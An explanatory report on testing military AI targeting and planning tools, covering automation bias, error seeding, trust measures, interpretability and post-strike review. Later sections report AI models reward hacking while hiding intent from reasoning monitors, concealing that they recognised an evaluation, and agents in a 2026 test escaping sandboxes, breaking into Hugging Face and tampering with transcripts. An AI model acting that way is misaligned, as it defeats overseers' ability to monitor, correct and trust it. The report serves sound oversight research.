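The results are harder to interpret than those for ordinary software, though. A conventional program usually gives the same answer to the same test, so a single new failure points to a fault. If an AI system passed 285 of 300 tests last month and 279 this month, the drop from 95 to 93 percent could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of that size, testers would need about 2,200 separate cases for each version. They could use fewer if they gave both versions the same cases.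 Testers also run regression tests only when someone reports a change, so the tests wouldn't catch a slow build-up of memory or a new enemy tactic.

Frequent updates add to the difficulty. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the services used to upgrade such software in blocks every couple of years. That left time for several stages of testing. AI updates may come within hours or days, especially in wartime. Shanahan suggested that units could have their own qualified testers, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. These testers could check small updates against local conditions. They would be less suited to approving a new model, because they couldn't judge thousands of cases between shifts and their commanders might be impatient to use it.

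Delaying an update can also be the riskier choice. Shanahan warns that an AI system without regular updates will "go stale" as the enemy works to corrupt it. If the enemy has already learned to hide launchers from the old version, a new one with only 300 clean trials may well be safer.

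## Do human decision-makers catch bad recommendations?

Testing won't find every fault, so armed forces rely on the person who approves a recommendation to catch the rest. Automation bias can lead that person to approve a strike on a farm truck without enough checking because the tool recommended it, or to overlook a launcher because the tool didn't flag it. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when the machine is more reliable.

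Both failures have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Patriot air-defence missiles' automated tracking and identification systems failed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own mistaken judgement.

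### What an acceptance rate hides

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right, and reviewers accept 95 percent of the right ones and 70 percent of the wrong ones. Each right recommendation they reject is an error that could, for example, let a launcher escape.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 70 | 30 | 100 |
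| All | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The reviewers and the tool together are right in 885 of 1,000 cases (855 plus 30), or 88.5 percent, compared with 90 percent for the tool alone. The reviewers catch 30 of the tool's 100 errors, but they also mistakenly reject 45 of its 900 correct recommendations.

The acceptance rate, here 92.5 percent, is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Reviewers who accepted every right recommendation and rejected 75 of the 100 wrong ones would have this acceptance rate and be right 97.5 percent of the time. Reviewers who accepted all 100 wrong recommendations and rejected 75 right ones would have the same rate but be right only 82.5 percent of the time.

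A more accurate tool makes the reviewers' job harder. If 990 of the 1,000 recommendations were right and the reviewers behaved as before, they would catch three errors and introduce about 50 new ones, cutting accuracy from 99 percent to about 94. They might also become less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

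So far, every error has counted the same. If a wrong strike is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed target, the 30 wrong strikes the reviewers prevented outweigh the 45 targets they lost, and the review is worth having even though it lowers accuracy. At the ratio of 20 used earlier for the fictional tool, the review reduces the loss from 2,000 units to 1,445.

It also matters which errors the reviewers catch. Suppose ten of the 100 wrong recommendations would lead to strikes on crowded buildings and count as a loss of 200 units each, while the other 90 count as 20 each. Reviewers who catch all ten and 20 of the others leave a loss of 1,445 units. Reviewers who catch none of the ten and 30 of the others leave a loss of 3,245. Both groups have the same accuracy, acceptance rate and share of errors caught.

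### People alone, the tool alone, and both together

A sound test therefore needs three arms: people deciding alone, the tool deciding alone, and people deciding with the tool's advice. Comparing people who have the advice with people alone shows whether the tool helps, and comparing them with the tool alone shows whether human review helps. Neither the Dane County bail trial nor the published results of the third DASH sprint covered all three arms.

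The Pentagon has asked industry for a way to test humans alone, AI alone and the two together. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited proposals for an "evaluation harness", a standard set of tools for testing any company's AI. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) quotes the requirement that tests show "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Experts are to assess workload, usability and mission performance in all three arms. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT and that the harness must simulate operational stress and failing networks. Companies had less than two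 weeks to respond.

A harness can only run the cases it is given, so to find out whether people catch bad recommendations, testers have to plant some, a practice known as seeding errors. The planted errors should resemble the tool's actual mistakes, because almost anyone will notice an obvious error, such as a nomination in the middle of a lake. For the fictional tool, testers might plant nominations of some of the former barracks that are now housing. For a planning tool, they might plant a plan that relies on infrared-guided weapons under cloud. They also need to include recommendations they know are right, so that they can detect reviewers who reject too many.

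Testers need to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate while keeping them rare enough to be realistic, and doing both takes many hours of review. If reviewers catch six of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 12 to 54 percent. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21 to 40 percent. With one error in every ten recommendations, 100 errors require 1,000 recommendations, which would take 83 hours to review at five minutes each. With one in every hundred, they require 10,000 recommendations and more than 800 hours. Testers could save time by planting errors more densely, but reviewers will probably look harder if they find errors often than if they rarely see one.

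The reviewers should be trained operators with the workload, interruptions and time limits of a real shift. Testers should report the share of right recommendations that reviewers accepted separately from the share of wrong ones that they rejected. Testers should also ask reviewers for their reasons, because a reviewer who rejects the housing block only because it is too far away would approve a closer one.

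### What experiments have found

General research on human-AI teams gives little reason to assume that a reviewer improves on a good tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, teams scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) below whichever of the person and the AI did better alone. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. Combining the two improved performance when people were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better.

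Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI. Across 1,955 results in 420 papers, teams of people and AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 70 percent of people working without AI. But teams again scored below whichever of the two did better alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

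Only 171 of the 1,955 results come with a measurement of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence that teams fall short than that AI helps people. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also somewhat overstates how good it is, as with the best DASH tool. The results varied so much between experiments that the average can't predict how a particular targeting cell would do. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain this correlation. If the pattern holds in targeting, a reviewer who checks information unavailable to the tool, such as a fresh report from troops nearby, may add more than one who looks at the same image again.

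Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the first large experiments on a military task. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries ten aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds, and asked them to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion, which they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. When it was attributed to an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25 percent among people with a little more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

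Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But changing an answer to follow advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and these participants had identified just 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, little better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, so a test of untrained people may measure their skill at the task more than their automation bias.

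In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, where people could check the advice against a guide, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as sex, trust in AI and practice scores.

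These figures overstate how well people, especially the public, resisted bad advice, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong and who had no right answer to give up. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did about as well in the test, cadets who were right and then received wrong advice abandoned the right answer about one time in ten. A similar estimate for the public is about one in three.

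That is encouraging, although Kahn and colleagues can't show that training made the difference, because the two surveys were three years apart and the public sample came from nine countries. The set-up also made it easier to resist bad advice than it would be in a targeting cell. The cadets gave their own answer before receiving any advice, whereas a staff officer usually sees the nomination first and has to find a reason to disagree with it.

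The paper's evidence of algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But they counted 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so they probably included trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. Keeping an answer that matches the AI's isn't rejecting its advice, so true aversion was probably much rarer than reported.

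The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other one. If officers rely on a tool because of its test record, a misleading record will mislead them, so whoever summarizes the test results strongly influences how much officers check the tool's recommendations.

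An Australian experiment found that labels like those of an AI vision system made no statistically significant difference to trainee officers' decisions to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees 12 short films each, some of them labelled, and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

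The trainees had been warned that labels could be wrong, and they could see the scene, so they may have ignored the labels. That would have kept wrong labels from misleading them, but they would also have lost the help of correct ones. In one set of films, based on the fitted model, they decided correctly about nine times in ten when the person carried a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the person carried a camera. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect. A targeting officer who reviews a nomination assembled from intercepts and old records has no scene to look at and might rely on the tool much more.

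The largest experimental study with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026). In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

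This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But approval rates can't show whether people catch errors. If reviewers approved 85 percent of the wrong nominations from officers and 75 percent of those from a system, they would show aversion to the system and still let three-quarters of its errors through. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. None of these experiments measured how many planted errors serving officers catch at the pace of a real campaign, which is what a fielding authority most needs to know.

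### Why trust is a poor substitute for reliance

Asking officers how far they trust a system is much easier than planting errors and waiting to see whether they catch them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. These findings help predict which systems officers will accept, but an officer who reports distrust in a survey may still approve every recommendation during a night shift.

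Researchers have tried to define calibrated trust by behaviour instead. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) notes that there is still no definitive, objective measure of it. The paper proposes comparing the reward a team earned with the most it could have earned by following the right opinion each time. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, with a wrong strike counting for 20 units and a miss for one, the team falls 1,445 units short of perfect calibration. Measuring consequences is an improvement on measuring feelings, but testers can do it only after the fact and only if they know what the right decision was.

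Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this last condition often fails. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI system which way to go. The system recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is injured. The hiker's trust was well calibrated, since the system was right about the distance. The mistake was treating the choice as a question of distance when it might have been better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

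Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes, from "large-world" problems, where they don't. Measuring whether trust is calibrated requires a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system, and a fixed set of goals and options. Small-world problems can have all three. In large-world problems, the advice may change what the user wants, and deciding what the options are may be harder than choosing between them. A measure of trust can then show whether someone was right to accept the system's answer, but not whether the system answered the right question.

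Benk and Sokol argue that decision theory can make calibration precise by assigning a value to every outcome, but only once somebody has defined the problem. They concede that judging the process instead of the outcome is difficult, and that few people would call the hiker's decision a success.

They make a conceptual argument and report no experiment, but it fits the difference between a target nomination and a course of action. A claim that a building is still a barracks is either true or false, so testers can plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. If a commander asks for the fastest way to take a bridge, the staff may need to ask whether to take the bridge at all, and counting accepted and rejected plans won't show whether anyone did. For plans, testers should also record whether the staff questioned the aim, added options of their own or asked for more time.

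### When approval has become a formality

Critics of military AI often point to how quickly people approve targets. A commentary in *Responsible Statecraft*, citing *+972 Magazine*, describes approvals cut to a few seconds of "rubber-stamping". Kahn and colleagues think similar early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected combatants, were probably wrong. In their view, its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, testing only the reviewers would miss the important decision, which was where commanders set the confidence threshold.

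Speed still limits how much anyone can check. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. That is about 180 times as many, so unless the force adds reviewers, each target gets less than one percent of the attention a target used to get.

But an expert may need only seconds to reject an obvious mistake, so a short review doesn't prove that the reviewer did no real checking. A low rejection rate doesn't prove it either, because reviewers should reject few recommendations from a tool that is right 99 percent of the time. The clearest evidence would be that reviewers accept wrong recommendations as often as right ones, since their approval would then carry no information about which were right. The reviewers in the earlier example accepted 95 percent of right recommendations and 70 percent of wrong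 ones, so their approval carried some information, though not much. If they had accepted 94 percent of the wrong ones, it would have carried almost none.

In the same exercise, testers can look for other signs that reviewers are really checking, such as taking longer over ambiguous cases than over clear ones and sometimes opening the source records. Testers could also attach one target's evidence to another target's nomination and see whether the cell approves the mismatched file, which would show that the cell had not read it.

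Sometimes the organisation, not the reviewer, is the reason a bad recommendation gets accepted. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior commanders. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) likewise argues that institutions that prize speed over deliberation will narrow commanders' choices before they know they had a choice. A reviewer in such a headquarters might have to justify every rejection in writing but no approvals, or might lack the authority to stop a strike.

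Testers can separate some of these causes by changing one condition at a time. If the same reviewers catch many more errors with five minutes per recommendation than with 14 seconds, they need more time or fewer recommendations. If they catch more when rejecting takes no more paperwork than approving, the procedure discourages rejection. If neither change helps, they probably lack the training or the information to recognise a bad recommendation.

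## What does understanding a system's reasoning add to testing?

Reviewers might catch more bad recommendations if they understood why the system made them. But people use "understanding" to mean four kinds of knowledge, and someone can have one without the others.

| What someone knows | Question it answers | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Does the advice rest on current and independent records? | Operator, lawyer, investigator |
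| Which inputs moved the result | Would the advice change if this fact were wrong? | Operator, commander, tester |
| What the model writes as its reasons | What is the case for this advice? | Commander, lawyer |
| What the model's internal mechanism does | What computation produced the advice? | Tester, investigator |

Suppose the fictional tool nominates a building as a barracks, with a score of 96 percent. To show where the data behind that nomination came from, the software has to record each item's origin and date as it passes through. Recording these details requires no insight into the model, but it would help with errors like the one behind the Iranian school strike. In that case, a model that reasoned "this building belongs to a base, so it is probably military" would have reasoned well from a false record.

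Testers can find out which inputs affected the result by removing or changing them. If the score falls to 94 percent without the satellite image and to 20 percent without the database entry, the nomination depends mainly on the entry. But if a second source copied the same entry, removing only one of the two may leave the score at 96 percent, and both will look unimportant. Testers have to remove both together to see how much the score depends on them.

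An influential input may also have a misleading connection to the result. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care kept more of them alive. Similarly, if convoys on a dangerous road suffered few losses because they always had escorts, a planning tool could learn to predict few losses there and recommend sending the next convoy without an escort.

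The reasons a language model writes are the easiest to obtain. They may appear in a reasoning trace, the steps it sets out before its answer, or in a justification it gives when someone asks later. Any officer can read either, but the text may leave out what produced the answer. For example, a model might recommend a northern river crossing because its training rewarded similar plans, but give the depth of the river as its reason.

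Interpretability is the study of a model's internal mechanism. Researchers record activations, the numbers the network computes as it works, and look for patterns that correspond to particular ideas. They then alter those patterns to see whether the model's answer changes. This work requires specialists and access to the model's internals, and a headquarters that rents a company's closed model may have neither.

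### Does trust require understanding?

Some people hold that a staff should not trust a recommendation unless it understands the reasoning behind it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should act on advice that could kill people without good reason to believe that it is sound in the case at hand.
2. Test results show how often a system's advice is sound across many cases, but not whether it is sound in this one.
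3. Only someone who understands the reasoning behind the advice can tell whether it is sound in this case.
4. So a staff should not act on advice whose reasoning it does not understand.

Few people would dispute the first premise, although waiting for better reasons can also get people killed. The second is true, but a good record is still a reason to believe advice in a single case, provided the case resembles those in the record. The third seems the weakest. An officer can check a nomination by sending a drone to look, without knowing how the tool works. Even an officer who follows the reasoning perfectly can be wrong, because "tracks, a hot engine and a long tube" describes a good decoy as well as a launcher.

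The opposing view is that proven reliability is enough, and its best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not sure how lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that this was false. Human experts can't always explain their judgments either, and a veteran analyst may recognise a launcher at a glance without being able to say how. On this view, turning down a more accurate tool because nobody can explain it will lead to avoidable deaths, and testers should put their effort into trials.

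One objection is that people act on a tool's advice, so the accuracy of their decisions matters rather than the tool's own accuracy. Suppose an opaque tool is right in 940 of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch ten of its 60 errors. A more readable tool is right in only 920, but reviewers catch 40 of its 80 errors. If reviewers never reject correct advice, they will be right 950 times with the opaque tool and 960 times with the readable one. Trials can test whether real reviewers would benefit this much, so a defender of proven reliability can accept the objection and test the staff and the tool together.

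A harder objection is that war offers too few representative trials, and that the enemy changes the conditions. The closest medical comparison is probably antibiotics rather than aspirin, because bacteria evolve resistance and the original trials then stop being a good guide. Doctors who know how a drug attacks bacteria can often predict which related drugs will also fail. A record of 300 successes on uncovered launchers would not show testers that netting would defeat the fictional tool. But if they knew that the tool recognised launchers by the straight shadow of the tube, they could similarly predict this failure and test netting before the enemy used it.

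This is a good objection, but it supports less than the original argument claims. It shows that testers need some understanding to decide what to test next and when old results no longer apply, not that every officer has to understand every nomination. How much understanding a staff needs depends largely on how many representative trials it has. A tool that finds trucks may produce thousands of checkable cases a month, and an up-to-date record could justify relying on it for that task. A plan to cross a particular river under fire may have no close precedent, so the staff has to examine the argument for it.

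CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes an unofficial dialogue in which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed that the choice of test methods should reflect how far people can interpret the system's parts. Testers who can see that a route planner never uses the weather report don't need hundreds of trials to learn that it will ignore a storm. If they can't see inside it, they have to vary the weather and check whether the routes change.

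For the river crossing, the staff needs a sound argument for the plan, which may differ from whatever caused the model to propose it. If the trace includes the claim that the far bank is firm enough for tanks, an engineer can check the bank, and the check is just as useful if the model produced that claim after selecting the plan. The cause matters when someone uses the trace to learn about the model itself, for example whether it tends to recommend northern crossings regardless of the ground.

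### What a model writes and what it computes

Reasoning traces are imperfect evidence about a model, but they have been very useful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* used one language model to check another's traces from programming tasks for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Monitoring the traces could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and a weaker model could monitor a stronger one. When the researchers also used the monitor to set rewards in training, behaviour improved at first. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating and learned to hide its intent.

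Google later produced a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning traces fell by 61 percent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who judged the model by its traces would have concluded that it was hacking much less, even as its conduct got worse.

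In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was a small run that contributed to no released model, and the percentages don't measure how often a military model would hide its reasons. The traces were still somewhat useful, since the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end.

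A developer can apparently make reasoning traces misleading without penalising their content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which open models were trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The models learned to cheat while their traces described honest attempts to solve the problem.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require the systems it buys to produce faithful, readable traces and make suppliers declare any limits on interpretability. Suppliers could honestly declare those limits today. Requiring faithful traces is riskier, because a contractor that trains a model until its traces satisfy inspectors may only teach it to write traces that inspectors like.

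Testers can partly check whether a reasoning trace includes what influenced the advice by adding a fact that shouldn't matter. Suppose they tell the system that the commander prefers the northern route, and 60 of 100 plans that had gone south now go north. If only 15 of those 60 traces mention the preference, the other 45 leave out what changed the advice. Lawyers and commanders would then have enough reason not to treat the trace as a full account. Even if most traces did mention the preference, that would be evidence only about the kind of influence tested.

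They would also have to repeat the check for each new model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

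Interpretability might fill the gap because it examines the computation directly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and Lindsey says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One promising approach turns a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

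*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. A copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so a description that leaves out important information tends to score badly. But training does not directly reward true descriptions, and a false phrase could survive if it helped the second copy rebuild the activation. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods, and a military tester would have to do the same.

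Cammarata is more hopeful about a fuller account, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary design improvements at least 99 percent were. If this holds for the models that armed forces use, it will make a tester's work much easier. Testers could still understand every neuron without knowing why the model made a particular recommendation, just as someone can know what every officer in a headquarters does without knowing why the headquarters chose a particular plan.

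### Finding faults before use

Before a system enters service, testers have time to compare what they find inside a model with how it behaves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If a planning model recognises a military exercise, the restraint it shows there may not carry over to a war, and its plans and traces may not reveal that it recognised the exercise.

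They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Armed forces might use such a tool to look for tampering that ordinary trials would miss.

But it is easier to find a fault this way than to rule one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". For example, suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that someone has tampered with a model, and their scan detects 40 percent of tampered models and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of clean ones. An alarm would raise the chance of tampering to 69 percent, while a clean result would lower it only to about 6 percent.

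An alarming result can justify holding a system back, limiting the conditions in which it is used, or designing new tests. For example, if the model's internals suggest that it recognises launchers partly by the snow around them, testers can photograph launchers on bare ground. A clean result can't justify fielding the system or skipping trials. An alarm alone shouldn't rule out a system permanently either, since about three alarms in ten would be false in this example.

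### Contesting a recommendation at the moment of decision

An officer who has to approve a nomination usually has little time to decide whether to doubt it. An explanation seems likely to help, but it can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

Some tools come with a second, simpler model that explains their outputs. In Proto (2021), Boris Babic distinguishes these after-the-fact explanations from models whose own steps people can follow, and finds the after-the-fact kind more worrying because it can mislead. For example, a simple rule such as "tracked vehicles near roads" might match the fictional tool's flags 95 percent of the time even if the tool relied on tyre marks in the mud. On dry ground, where there are no such marks, the tool would fail but the explanation would still look sensible.

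*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help users predict what a system will do, justify their decisions, and make clinicians and AI more accurate together. That is possible, but experiments give reason for caution. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved results, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

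Those participants weren't officers, and the AI was far weaker than current models, but later evidence isn't encouraging either. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. The Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's study stopped favouring intelligence from humans over intelligence from the system once they had more detail, which is good if the system's nominations are sound but dangerous if they aren't.

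Even a gain in accuracy can hide a worse result. Recall the reviewers who accepted 95 percent of 900 right recommendations and 70 percent of 100 wrong ones. Suppose an explanation raises these rates to 98 and 85 percent:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations rejected | 45 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 70 | 85 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 885 | 897 |
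| Loss, if a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a miss | 1,445 | 1,718 |

The reviewers make 12 more correct decisions, but the loss rises by almost a fifth because they approve 15 more wrong strikes. To detect this, testers have to plant errors and compare reviewers' decisions using the same display with and without its explanation.

An explanation probably helps more if it gives the officer something to check. A paragraph on why the building is a barracks mostly gives reasons to accept the nomination. An officer who is told that the score would fall from 96 to 20 percent if the 2019 database entry were wrong can ask for a newer record, without trusting the model's account of its own reasoning. For a course of action, the explanation could give the assumption that would most change the plan if it were false, such as that the far bank is firm. At 14 seconds per decision, the officer may not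 have time to follow up even one line like this.

An officer can justifiably delay or reject a recommendation if its explanation has a gap or relies on an outdated source. To approve one, the officer needs evidence from outside the system or a test record that covers this kind of case, even if the explanation is convincing, because a model can write a convincing explanation for a bad recommendation too.

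### Explaining an error afterwards

After a wrong strike, investigators have to find out whether the tool misread an image, relied on an old record or followed a badly chosen reward. Engineers would need to retrain the model to fix the first fault, correct the database to fix the second and change the reward to fix the third. Asking the model why it nominated the target is a poor way to find out which fault occurred, because its answer will be new text that may have little to do with the original computation.

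Investigators may have little to work with after an AI incident, as a civilian case shows. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how the evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and on a message board the agents had used. METR could not question the main model, and neither its report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining that model's activations.

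The agents had also tried to tamper with their transcripts, which they believed a scorer would read, and researched ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found successful alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The traces were still valuable. OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

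Lindsey sees a growing need for this kind of forensic work, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. This is easier than proving that a model has no faults, because investigators have a specific event and can test rival explanations of it. Suppose they rerun the nomination of the wrongly struck building 50 times with the old database entry and 50 times with a corrected one. If the tool nominates the building 48 times with the old entry and never with the new one, the old entry caused the nomination. Investigators can establish this without looking inside the model, but they may need to look inside if the inputs were correct and the advice was still bad.

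A finding like this can justify correcting the entry and searching for others like it. It can't show how many other nominations rested on stale records, which would take an audit of a wider sample. It also doesn't settle who was responsible. Even if the old entry caused the nomination, investigators still have to ask who left it in the database and who set a pace that gave reviewers no time to open it.

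## What should be tested after decisions have been made?

In post-decision review, testers audit both accepted and rejected recommendations, using the records and whatever people have learned since. They include recommendations that nobody has complained about, whereas investigators usually examine a strike only if somebody already suspects that it was wrong. Earlier tests can only predict how often the advice will be wrong and how officers will use it in a real campaign. Review can measure both, show whether they are changing, and trace the causes of particular harm.

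Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, thinks that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Review comes too late for the people a wrong strike has killed, so it can't replace earlier tests. But a staff in a long campaign will use the same tool for many more decisions, and review can help prevent it from repeating mistakes.

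### Records to keep at the time

Reviewers can test only what somebody recorded. For each nomination, including the rejected ones, they need:

- the inputs and their dates
- the versions of the model and the database
- the options and warnings on the screen, in the order the officer saw them
- the time the officer spent and the files the officer opened
- the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it

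Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend logging and want one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that involves such a system.

Software can record most of this automatically. Officers take longer to write down their reasons, so the staff could ask for a one-line reason on a random tenth of decisions, including both approvals and rejections. Officers should write it before they know the outcome, because hindsight will change what they remember.

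A 2019 strike shows what happens without such records. American helicopters attacked a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two farm labourers and maiming a third. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, from a book by Katrina Manson. The detection was correct in that there was a vehicle, so a log of detections alone would show no error. Reviewers would also need to know what the screen showed the commander about who was inside.

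### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, testers load the same model and the database as it stood at the time, then ask for the recommendation again. If the recommendation differs, either the record is incomplete or the system varies between runs, so they should run it many times. Planners who don't know what happened next can then judge whether the recommendation was the best available given that data.

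Testers next correct one input at a time, as in the earlier example of the outdated database entry, to find out which error changed the advice. They can do the same with the people. Suppose 40 officers who have never seen the case each get the original time limit. Half see the original screen, and half see one that displays the age of the satellite image in large type. If 18 of 20 approve the strike on the original screen and only six of 20 approve it on the other, the display probably contributed to the error. (These officers know that nobody will die, so the size of the effect in combat could be different.)

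Replay works less well for a plan than for a nomination. Testers can find out what the system would have recommended if it had been given a correct map, but not how the enemy would have responded to that plan.

### Auditing approved nominations

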